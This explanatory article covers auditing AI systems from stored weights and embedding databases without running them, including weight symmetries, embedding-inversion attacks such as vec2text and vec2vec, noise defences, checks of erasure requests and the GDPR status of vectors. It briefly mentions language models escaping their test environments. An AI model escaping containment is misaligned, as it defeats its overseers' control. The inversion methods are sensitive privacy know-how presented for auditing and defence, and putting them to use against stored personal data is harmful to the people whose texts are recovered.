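# Auditing AI systems from stored vectors without running the model: what it can and cannot show for regulatory compliance

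## Stored vectors, and what it means not to run the model

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of whether the system, and the way its developer built it, meets a stated requirement. In most audits, the auditor runs the system on chosen inputs and judges the outputs, but some auditors cannot run it. Suppose a regulator is investigating a company that uses a neural network to rank job applicants. The company hands over a checkpoint, which is a file of the numbers the network learned in training, and a copy of a vector database, which represents each applicant's CV as a list of several hundred numbers. It does not supply a server, application code or a login. The auditor can open both files and do arithmetic on their contents, but cannot submit a CV and see how it is ranked.

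How far this auditor can get depends first on where the numbers came from.

### Weights, embeddings and saved activations

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying by numbers called weights, adding, and passing the results through simple fixed functions, layer after layer. The weights start at small random values, and training adjusts them, example by example, in whatever direction lowers the network's error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses the same ones for every user and every input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers long treated weights as the end product of training and have lately begun to treat large collections of published weights as data in their own right.

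Weights depend on the training data and the training procedure, not on anything a user types later. This dependence is sometimes visible. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examined small networks that play simple video games on a board of ten by ten cells. If no object ever appeared in a given cell during training, the weights attached to that cell received no correction and kept their small starting values. A plot of the first layer's weights by size is therefore nearly a record of where objects appeared on the board during training.

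An embedding is a vector that a model computes to represent one item, such as a text, an image or a person. It depends on the item as well as on the weights, so the same CV gets a different vector when the company changes its model. The word can mislead an auditor because a language model's checkpoint also contains an "embedding table", which has one row of weights for each word or word-piece in the vocabulary. Those rows exist before anyone submits a document, whereas somebody had to run the model on a CV to produce each vector in the applicant database.

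Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while turning an input into an output. They are normally discarded when the run ends, but developers sometimes save them for debugging or research. Like embeddings, they depend on both the weights and the input, and whoever saved them also chose the inputs. For example, activations from ten thousand customer-service conversations contain no direct evidence about how the same model handles a medical question.

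### A network small enough to read

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is a simple example of how stored numbers relate to behaviour. Many networks use the function ReLU between layers. It returns its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

For the input (7, 4), the hidden units take the values 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For (4, 7), they take the values 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. The network computes the distance between its inputs, |x1 − x2|. Its file would hold six weights: 1 and −1 into the first hidden unit, −1 and 1 into the second, and 1 and 1 from the hidden units to the output.

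Swapping the two hidden units changes the file from 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 to −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1. Four of the six numbers change, but the output stays the same for every input because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. With the units in their original order, multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the file to 10, −10, −1, 1, 0.1, 1. Because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z), the unit's value is ten times larger, but the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase and the output is again unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor.

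*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) sets out the general theory of such changes, called symmetries, which transform the weights but leave the output the same for every input. A ReLU layer with d hidden units admits d! orderings and d free scaling factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). For a layer of 32 units, the width that Goworek and colleagues used, that is about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, not counting the scaling. Which symmetries exist depends on the function between the layers. Scaling fails for tanh, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, but flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the output unchanged. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow even more symmetries. Inside each attention head, the component that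 relates one word to another, the "query" weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix as long as the "key" weights compensate for it.

Some networks have symmetries other than reordering and scaling. In a trivial example, a unit whose incoming weight is zero outputs zero whether the constant added to it is 0 or −1. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes it as unknown when a network has no such extra symmetries.

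Weights paired with an architecture fully specify what a network does on all inputs (Atkinson, 2024, *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*). If the small network used tanh instead of ReLU with the same six weights, its two hidden units would always cancel, and the output would be zero for every input. An auditor therefore cannot determine what a network computes from a checkpoint that holds only numbers, with no record of the functions between the layers.

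The second is that the behaviour is not obvious from the stored numbers. The list 10, −10, −1, 1, 0.1, 1 does not look like a distance, and an auditor who ranked units by the size of their incoming weights would wrongly conclude that the first was dominant. Finding the function takes a minute of algebra here, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* calls it impractical to write out the function for networks in general.

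Symmetries can also test whether an inspection method detects what a network computes or only surface patterns in its weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, took two tanh networks of 105 weights, trained on simulated patients with a relationship planted in the data, then reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, recovered the planted relationships from the raw weights at almost the same strength as before (2.44 against 2.35 in one network, 1.71 against 1.72 in the other). Two tiny networks are limited evidence, but the test is easy to run, and any proposed method of reading weights should pass it.

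### Where inspection stops and running begins

One run of a network from an input to an output is a forward pass. Static inspection means examining stored vectors without any forward pass of the audited model. Goworek and colleagues worked to a rule of this kind when they asked two language models to translate a game-playing network back into an ordinary program. The language models could analyse the weights with Python, a programming language, but could not execute the network or any of its layers on inputs, and could not simulate the game. (The rule was an instruction and not a technical lock, though a later check by another AI agent found no breach.)

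Much calculation still counts as static under this rule. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to compute the overall size of the weights attached to each cell of the game board, without giving the network any input. The resulting heatmap shows a player confined to a row at the bottom of the board for Breakout, and the maze for Pac-Man. But such a heatmap can be manipulated, because in a ReLU network anyone could rescale a unit that responds to one corner of the board and brighten that corner on the map without changing any moves. Nothing in ordinary training encourages this, but a developer with something to hide might do it.

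Reasoning about all inputs at once is also static, because it doesn't require running the model on any of them. In the small network, ReLU never returns a negative number and both outgoing weights are positive, which proves that y cannot be negative for any input.

It is harder to tell whether an audit runs the model when a second model does the reading. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains a language model to diagnose faults in toy transformers of about 2,000 weights from the weights themselves. All the forward passes take place in the language model, so the inspection of the toy transformer is static. The paper proposes, as a next step, reader models that execute parts of the target's computation while they reason, which would count as running the target. The same distinction applies to embeddings. A program that turns stored embeddings back into text may be a neural network, but running it does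 not count as running the audited system unless it tests its guesses by feeding them through the company's own embedding model.

Computing a network's output from its weights clearly counts as running the model, though this is easy to overlook. An auditor who knows the architecture can write the network's formula in a script, load the weights from the checkpoint, enter the numbers for one CV and read off the result. This is a forward pass, even though it involves no server or login. The hand calculation for (7, 4) above was also a run of the small network.

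It is easy to lose track of whether a study ran the model. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that language models can "natively" read weights. The critic Matthew Honnibal objected that the phrase covered very different set-ups. According to Goworek and colleagues' account of his objection, only three of the experiments used raw weights alone, while every experiment on a language model used Python and one set also used forward passes. Liu and Yang compared three conditions. In the first, the reader had the weights in the prompt and no tools. In the second, the reader had a calculator containing the weights and a function that returned the network's predictions. In the third, the calculator provided only the predictions. Only the first condition rules out running the network, although most people would also describe the second as weight access.

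An auditor with a complete checkpoint, a description of the architecture and enough hardware has what they need to run the model, though not necessarily the whole product around it. An auditor who has "no means of running the system" and is limited to static inspection therefore lacks at least one of these, or lacks permission to run the model.

### Kinds of access, and why an auditor might have only files

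Most writing on AI audits gets its terms for access from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper borrows "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing, and adds "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". The last row of the table, which describes the auditor with the checkpoint and the database, is not from that paper.

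| Access | What the auditor gets | Can the auditor run the model on chosen inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's design | Yes |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internals, such as input embeddings, activations or output probabilities | Yes |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure on the internals, carried out indirectly, with no copy of the weights | Yes |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | Yes |
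| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Not by itself |
| Files only | Stored weights, embeddings or saved activations | No |

The four "box" levels are cumulative, so each one includes the ability to query the system. An auditor with only files fits none of them, because they have files that a black-box auditor lacks but cannot query the system. People often cite the paper for its case that white-box access allows far more scrutiny than black-box access. That case does not carry over to static audits, because much of it rests on techniques that run the model. Auditors use gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output, to search for inputs that make a system fail. Computing gradients requires a forward pass followed by a backward one. Further training, which can bring suppressed abilities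 back to the surface, requires many such passes. Of the white-box techniques that Casper and colleagues list, only the study of a network's internal mechanisms can be done, in part, on a stored file.

An auditor's access to a system depends on the auditor's position. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes white-box access as typical for a company's internal teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, grey- or white-box for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers and users. It does not include the case where an auditor has files but no working system, which can arise in several ways.

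Companies guard model weights as trade secrets because anyone who copies a checkpoint has copied the product. But a company might share a database of embeddings, or a small subset of its weights, more readily than the code and data around them. Casper and colleagues consider a small subset of weights unlikely to pose much of a security risk. Liu and Yang observe that hospitals, regulators and reviewers increasingly receive models without the data behind them. What a company will share voluntarily may differ from what an authority can legally demand.

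Reading a file also costs less than running the model. Large models need expensive hardware, while a file needs only disk space and a program that opens it. The saving shrinks if a language model reads the file. When Goworek and colleagues had a smaller model try to find which of two 190-million-weight language models had been tampered with, the runs that reached the turn limit each used about 10 million input tokens (word-pieces).

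Running a model can also be dangerous. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Goworek and colleagues cite language models escaping their test environments as the motive for auditing models without running them. However, OpenAI's precautions for Astra include encrypting its checkpoints, and an auditor cannot use an encrypted checkpoint without the key.

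Finally, the system may no longer exist. If the applicant-ranking company switched off its product two years ago, the servers and the surrounding software may be gone, and anyone investigating a complaint about a past rejection may have only the backup files.

If secrecy is the only obstacle to running the model, the auditor doesn't have to be restricted to files. Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces that carry out an auditor's procedures without releasing the weights, and secure rooms on the developer's premises. The rooms follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. Either approach would let the auditor run the model. Static inspection is easier to justify when running the model is unsafe or no longer possible.

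### Three questions to put to the files

An auditor with stored vectors may want to know what data they contain, what the model represents, or what the system will do. The small network shows that the answers to these questions can differ widely.

Saved activations can reveal part of a person's input. If the file holds the pair (3, 0) for someone, the auditor can conclude that this person's first input exceeded the second by exactly 3. The auditor can't tell whether the inputs were 7 and 4 or 103 and 100, because both pairs produce the same activations. The auditor can work all this out without knowing what the company did with the output.

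Representation concerns which differences between inputs show up in a model's internal numbers. In the small network, the larger input can be identified by which hidden unit is above zero. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's vectors, would learn to tell the two cases apart without error. But the output is the same for (7, 4) and (4, 7), so the network represents which input is larger without using that information in its answer. If the inputs were the ages of two applicants, an auditor could correctly report that the model represents who is older, but would be wrong to infer that it favours either of them.

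In principle, the absence of information from a model's internal representations is more informative to an auditor than its presence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than any number of sample conversations. A single failed probe doesn't establish this, because another classifier might succeed.

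What a system will do depends on more than its model. Vadlamani and colleagues stress that a deployed AI system rarely consists of one model; it includes data collection, other models, software and people, and its behaviour shifts as users and data change. For example, the small network might compare the salary an applicant asks for with the salary on offer, in thousands, and the company's software might reject anyone for whom y is greater than 5. That cut-off is in the application code, so another company could use an identical checkpoint, with the same six weights, but set the cut-off at 50 and reject almost nobody.

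## Recovering text from stored embeddings

The company that ranks job applicants might tell the regulator that its vector database contains only numbers, not CVs. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) call this a common assumption and warn that organisations which store only embeddings, for example to meet a policy of holding as little data as possible, may be keeping recoverable text without realising it. Researchers test the assumption by trying to reconstruct a text from its embedding, a method called embedding inversion.

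An embedding has more than enough room for the wording of a short text. A vector of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, takes up 24,576 bits, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 take fewer than 500. An embedding model may still lose the wording, but not because the vector is too small.

### Guess, re-embed, correct

The best-known inversion method is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It looks for the text whose embedding is closest to the stored one:

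```
x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)
```

Here φ is the embedding model, also called the encoder, and e is the stored vector. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens, too many to try them all, so Vec2text uses two trained language models. The first takes the stored vector and writes a guess. To train it, Morris and colleagues ran the encoder on millions of texts and had the model learn to predict each text from its vector. The encoder then turns this guess into a vector. The second model, the corrector, receives the stored vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess, which the encoder also turns into a vector. The difference is zero if a guess is exactly right and otherwise depends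 on what is wrong with it. The corrector has learned from many examples which changes of wording shrink the difference.

In one of the paper's examples, the stored vector came from a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. Vec2text needed four rounds to recover it:

| Round | Date of birth | Place of birth | Description | Cosine with the stored vector |
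|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess differed from the original only by a comma.

Vec2text runs the embedding model in every round of correction, so it is not static inspection, though it does not use the product built around the database. Running the model makes a large difference to how much text is recovered. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without giving it the vectors of its own guesses, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the corrector that was given them.

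An auditor can often get access to the encoder easily. Morris and colleagues point out that many companies rely on the same few large embedding models, and an auditor can usually open an account with the same provider. They estimated that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each, enough to train an inverter, cost $35 in 2023. An auditor cannot do this if the company trained its own encoder and has not handed it over.

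### How much text comes back

Morris and colleagues' main result is for 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model. A single guess without correction recovered none of the passages exactly. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 41%, and adding a search that kept several candidate texts at each round raised this to 92%. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the test with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released, and got 94%. The result is therefore reliable for those models and that kind of text, but it provides little evidence about other conditions.

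Text length affects recovery most. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as the encoder, Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of web passages exactly at about 32 tokens and 8% at about 81 tokens. The exact wording is lost well before the content, and reconstructions of the longer passages still scored 84 out of 100 for shared words, regardless of order. On news articles of 128 tokens, the longest texts in the study, that score was about 52. A CV may be several times that length, so recovery depends heavily on whether the company embedded each CV whole or split it into short passages, which are easier to invert because each has its own vector.

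Elaasar and Lopes compared encoders and kinds of text using texts of similar length, 60 to 80 characters, or about a short sentence. They trained vec2text for GTR-base and for two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, then tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

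| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The health-related texts were chatbot requests, not medical records, and the researchers selected them by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine". They were the easiest to recover, possibly because many such requests follow stock patterns, but the experiment didn't test this. Every encoder's recovery rate fell on the paraphrases, which keep the meaning of the general instructions but change the wording.

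One study recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9%. They used the same encoder but allowed at most five rounds of correction, kept only one candidate text at a time, and trained on general web passages instead of Wikipedia. They state that their figures are not an upper bound on recovery. A recovery rate describes one attack on one kind of text, so a company cannot cite the 9% as a property of its encoder.

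An inversion tool can recover personal details even when it can't recover the full text. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on the first 32 tokens of hospital notes, in which other researchers had put invented names where the patients' names had been removed. It recovered 26% of these excerpts exactly but 89% of the full names. Some names were slightly wrong, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". Seputis and colleagues tested vec2text on leaked passwords, which have little meaning that a language model could use. From ada-002 vectors, it recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

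### When the auditor does not have the encoder

An auditor who has only the stored files may not know which model produced the vectors. Their length is a weak clue, because many encoders produce vectors of the same length. Five of the seven encoders used in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produce vectors of 768 numbers.

Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, works without the original encoder. It requires a large collection of the unknown vectors, a second encoder that the auditor can run freely, and a rough idea of what the documents are, such as English text. The method relies on the conjecture that encoders trained for the same purpose arrange texts in much the same pattern, even though their coordinates differ. Vec2vec trains a neural network to translate vectors from the unknown space into the known one. A second network is trained to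 distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Translating a vector to the other space and back must also return the original vector, and texts that were close together before translation must stay close afterwards. The auditor can then apply an inversion method made for the known encoder to the translated vectors. Because the audited encoder never runs, this counts as static inspection.

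The reconstructions are much rougher than vec2text's. Jha and colleagues applied the method to 50 emails from the energy company Enron and asked the language model GPT-4o whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. With the best pair of encoders, the answer was yes for 80% of the emails; the best figure for tweets was 67%. A partial leak was enough to count towards these percentages. An email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". An auditor could learn the email's topic from this but could not quote the email.

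Medical records were harder to translate for many pairs of encoders. Jha and colleagues measured how often a translated vector was closest to the correct one of 8,192 records. The rate ranged from 1% to 100%, and the perfect scores came from two encoders built on the same base model.

The method also needs many vectors. In a test with one pair of encoders, a translator trained on 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder found the correct text 1% of the time, while one trained on 50,000 did so 81% of the time. The method would probably not work for a company with a few thousand applicants. Even a large applicant database would be harder than the experiment, because Jha and colleagues used texts from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers for both encoders, whereas an auditor would have vectors of CVs from the unknown encoder and would have to find similar texts for the known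 one. A successor, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces the neural translator with linear transformations, which multiply each vector by a matrix.

### Noise and other defences

A company can make inversion harder by adding a small random number to each component of a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base, with a factor λ that sets the size of the noise. At λ = 0.01, search worked nearly as well as before, but the reconstructions fell to 13% of their earlier score for matching word sequences. At λ = 0.1, search stopped working. (The paper's text describes search as preserved at this level, but its detailed results show scores near zero.)

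There is so little room between the two settings because the noise adds up across all the components of a vector. GTR-base vectors have length 1 and 768 components. At λ = 0.01, the noise has a total length of about 0.28, and the noisy vector still has a cosine of about 0.96 with the original. That is close enough to find the right document, but a guess with a cosine of 0.99 can still have the wrong birthday, as the Nabo Gass example shows. At λ = 0.1, the noise is almost three times as long as the original vector.

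Noise that stops vec2text may not stop a simpler method. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) compared attacks including vec2text and an older technique, in which a small network predicts which words occurred in the text but not their order. On unprotected vectors, vec2text recovered 60% of the sensitive words and the word predictor 53%. Under heavy noise, vec2text dropped to 7%, but the word predictor still recovered 19%. An auditor who tried only vec2text would have underestimated what the vectors contained. That much noise also badly damaged the embeddings, cutting their score on a sentence similarity test from 74 to 29.

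Tsai and colleagues propose adding more noise to the embedding components that respond most to the information the owner wants to hide. On hospital notes, this reduced vec2text's recovery rate for patients' diseases from 70% to 18%, while ordinary noise of the same strength reduced it to 23%. The owner has to decide in advance what is sensitive, and anything they leave out gets less protection.

Rounding has a similar effect. When Seputis and colleagues stored each component as an 8-bit number, vec2text's score for matching word sequences fell from 59 to 19 on one collection of arguments, while search results did not change. Companies also round vectors to save space, so an auditor may face this obstacle even where nobody meant to protect the text. Seputis and colleagues caution that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train an inverter on rounded vectors. A rounded vector of 768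 components still has 6,144 bits, far more than a short text needs.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, reject another defence, multiplying every vector by a secret number, because anyone can undo it by rescaling the vectors to length 1. For each document, their own system uses a language model to write ten questions that the document could answer, and stores the vectors of those questions instead of the document's. Vec2text can then recover a question at best. On a word-overlap score where 1 is a perfect match, the reconstructions averaged 0.27 against the original documents, compared with 0.36 to 0.44 with added noise and 0.69 to 0.98 with no defence. An attacker who knew how the system worked and combined several questions averaged 0.34. Some of that overlap will be common words such as "the", but the questions also name the document's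 subjects.

### What a success and a failure each show

If an auditor can correctly reconstruct a passage of a CV from a stored vector, the passage is recoverable, even if the company assumed it was not. But the auditor usually has no original to check the reconstruction against. Fluent text is not evidence of accuracy, because a language model writes fluently whatever vector it receives. A better check is to encode the reconstruction and compare the result with the stored vector. Morris and colleagues treat a cosine similarity of exactly 1 as confirmation, because they found no sign in their experiments that different texts share a vector. With a lower score, the details remain uncertain, and if the company added noise at λ = 0.01, even the true text would score only about 0.96.

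A reconstruction can also contain details that come from the language model's learned patterns rather than from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not run their inverter without the target embedding, so they cannot say how much of the 47.4% came from the vectors and how much from the predictable phrasing of health questions. An auditor can make a rough version of this comparison by giving the inverter other applicants' vectors. If "five years of experience in sales" appears in most of the reconstructions, it is weak evidence about any one applicant.

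A failed reconstruction is much harder to interpret. For example, Morris and colleagues trained two versions of vec2text for ada-002, one for texts of up to 32 tokens and one for texts of up to 128, but released only the second. When Seputis and colleagues used the released version on 32-token passages, it recovered 4.8% exactly. The unreleased version had recovered 60.9% of passages of that length from the same encoder. An auditor with only the released version might have reported that the database was fairly safe, when the low figure came mostly from using the wrong version of the tool.

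Controls make a failure more informative. The auditor can write or collect CVs of the same length and style, embed them with the same encoder, apply the same rounding and run the inverter on the results. If it recovers the names from 90 of 100 test CVs but from none of the company's vectors, the company's vectors probably differ from the test vectors, perhaps because of noise or because the company removed names before embedding. If the inverter also fails on the test CVs, the auditor has learned nothing about the database. Training a suitable inverter takes some effort. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train theirs for text-embedding-3-small.

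### Checking an erasure request

Suppose an applicant, Lena Brandt, asks the company to erase her data, and the company says it has. The regulator obtains a copy of the vector database, which holds 100,000 vectors. None of the inversion studies tested this kind of check, so the auditor has to reason from how vector search works.

An auditor should first check what the database stores beside the vectors, which usually includes an identifier for each one and often a name, a date or the text itself. If Brandt's applicant number is still there, the auditor can look up her record without any mathematics. If the number is gone, the database may still hold her vectors without a label.

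To search unlabelled vectors for the name "Lena Brandt", an auditor must first convert the name into a vector, which takes at least one forward pass of the encoder. The search then ranks the stored vectors by their similarity to that vector. This ranking doesn't use the encoder, and comparing one query with 100,000 vectors of 768 numbers takes about 77 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

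The CV that Brandt originally submitted is a much better query than her name alone. Vector search finds texts with similar content rather than texts that contain a given word, and a CV's vector depends on jobs, schools and skills as well as the name. If the auditor cuts the CV into passages as the company did and embeds them with the same encoder, any of their vectors that survive in the store should match with a similarity of almost exactly 1. A best match of 0.93 would be ambiguous, because it could come from an earlier version of her CV or from the CV of someone with a similar career. The auditor could then invert that vector and check the recovered text for her name or something close to it.

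If an older copy of the database still labels Brandt's vectors with her applicant number, the auditor can use those vectors as the queries and do the whole check without running the encoder.

Searching with the wrong encoder can wrongly suggest that a text is not in the collection. Jha and colleagues compared vectors of the same texts from different encoders without translating them. When the encoders were built on different base models, the similarity was close to zero and the search almost never found the right text. If the company changed its embedding model last year and kept the old collection, a query from the new model would miss Brandt's old vectors.

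A match shows that the company still had the vector when it made the copy. Whether a leftover vector counts as personal data is a legal question. If there is no match, the auditor can test the search on applicants who should still be in the database. If the search finds all 200 people tested, it probably misses fewer than 1.5% of records like theirs. This figure applies only to vectors that the company stored in the same way and in the same file.

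Brandt's data could survive elsewhere. Many databases mark a deleted record as hidden and erase its contents from the disk only later, so an auditor who searches through the database's normal interface may miss a vector that is still on the disk. The index, a separate structure that speeds up searches, may contain its own compressed copy of each vector. A system like Feng and colleagues' would store vectors of questions about Brandt's CV, but not of the CV itself, and would keep the link to her in a separate table. If the company deleted only that table, the question vectors would remain, and searching with her CV would not reliably find them.

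Backups are harder still to check, because the regulator sees only the copies it receives. The company may also have nightly backups, a duplicate on a second server, an engineer's test export, or a copy with the firm that hosts its database. If it restores a backup from before the deletion, Brandt's vectors return to the live system unless someone repeats the deletion. To check whether this could happen, the auditor needs a list of the copies, their expiry dates, and the log of deletions that the company reapplies after a restore.

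## When stored numbers count as personal data or as copies of works

When one of Lena Brandt's vectors remains in the applicant database, the company has failed to erase her data only if that vector is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers stored data whether or not anyone uses them. Copyright law can also apply to a copy that nobody reads or plays. So far, the authorities and courts that have considered whether stored numbers count as personal data or as copies of works have relied mainly on outputs, published research and descriptions of how training works, rather than on inspecting stored files.

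### When a vector relates to someone identifiable

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, gives the current official account of the difference in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It adopted them in July 2026 as a draft for public consultation.

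Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. The company computed Brandt's vectors from a description of her career and used them to rank her, so they relate to her through both content and purpose. The EDPB considers no technical analysis necessary when an organisation clearly uses data to evaluate a specific person. The live applicant database is therefore personal data in the company's hands, even if nobody could turn the vectors back into text. People can't read the vectors, but the EDPB (2024) notes in an earlier opinion on AI models, Opinion 28/2024, that information can relate to someone even in a form that only software can read.

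Vectors without labels, like the one that may have survived Brandt's request, are harder to classify. Under the EDPB's definition, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. For example, an advertising firm that recognises visitors by their device settings identifies them, even if it never learns who they are.

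According to the GDPR's introductory recitals, a person is identifiable if someone could single them out by "means reasonably likely to be used". Data can be anonymous even if the likelihood of identification is not zero, as long as it is insignificant. A method generally doesn't count if it is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, money or labour. The EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as a ban in law, so the company cannot make its vectors anonymous merely by having an outside analyst promise not to invert them. A method still counts if the analyst lacks the skill to use it but could easily hire someone who has it.

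The expense and effort of inverting embeddings therefore matter legally. The EDPB says that most documented re-identification techniques need limited resources and run in a reasonable time on ordinary hardware, and that AI agents will probably make them cheaper. Morris and colleagues estimate that embedding enough documents to train an inverter costs little, so a company that uses a widely sold encoder would struggle to argue that inversion takes disproportionate effort. An outsider might have no practical way to invert the embeddings if the encoder never left the company.

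Inferences must also be accurate enough to identify someone. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff and gets one right but can't tell which, so this doesn't identify anyone. Much the same applies to a reconstructed CV that the auditor can't check. A single confirmed reconstruction is enough, though, because the EDPB treats a dataset as personal data if even some of the people in it are identifiable, unless the organisation handles their records separately.

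The guidelines also set out three criteria for anonymity. Data that meet all three can safely be treated as anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. The table applies the criteria to unlabelled CV vectors and to a language model's weights. The EDPB mentions AI models but not embeddings when it discusses inference, so the middle column extends its reasoning to embeddings.

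| Criterion | Unlabelled CV vectors | Weights of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation: no unique combination of values belongs to one person | Nearly always fails, because different CVs rarely share a vector; an auditor can check by counting duplicates | Usually contain no separate records to isolate |
| No Linkage: nobody can match a record to the same person's data elsewhere | Fails if someone has the CV and the encoder, or an older copy with labels | Usually contain no separate records to link |
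| No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | Fails if inversion recovers personal details, or if a match shows that someone applied | The main risk; testing it usually means prompting the model |

Anyone who matches Brandt's CV to a leftover vector learns that she applied to this company, even if the vector has no name attached and is hard to invert. In a similar EDPB example, someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex belongs to a rowing club. The company has the encoder and may still have Brandt's CV in a backup or an email, so her leftover vector is very probably personal data for the company. An auditor can show this from files alone if an older copy of the database still labels the vector.

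### The same file in different hands

Whether stored numbers count as personal data may change when the file passes to someone else. The leading judgment is *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed them to a third party in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about this recipient.

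The court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, as the law firm Clifford Chance explains in *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). They were also personal data for the recipient only if the recipient could reasonably identify the authors. But the SRB had to inform people when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were then. It therefore had to name the recipient even if the recipient could not identify them.

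The decisive evidence was about who could connect a comment to a person, and no inspection of the comments could have supplied it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) draws the general conclusion that anonymity is not an intrinsic property of data. An auditor who receives a vector database therefore has to ask in what capacity they hold it:

- An audit firm that works on the company's instructions takes on the company's perspective. If the company can identify the applicants, the vectors are personal data for the firm too.
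- An independent researcher judges the vectors by what the researcher could do with them, including with hired help.
- A regulator may have the power to demand the list that links vectors to applicants. Where the law gives access to such information, the EDPB counts that access as a means reasonably likely to be used.

*EDPS v SRB* also affects how the company arranges an audit. When it collects CVs, it must tell applicants who will receive their data, including any audit firm, even if the firm will see only vectors.

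The EDPB allows a company to show that its data are anonymous using a simplified test that ignores differences between holders, but a third party cannot use this test to prove that the company's data are personal. A researcher who inverts a vector in a laboratory with a copy of the encoder shows that the vector contains recoverable text. To show that the vector is personal data for a particular holder, the researcher also needs evidence that this holder can get the encoder or can pass the file to someone who has it.

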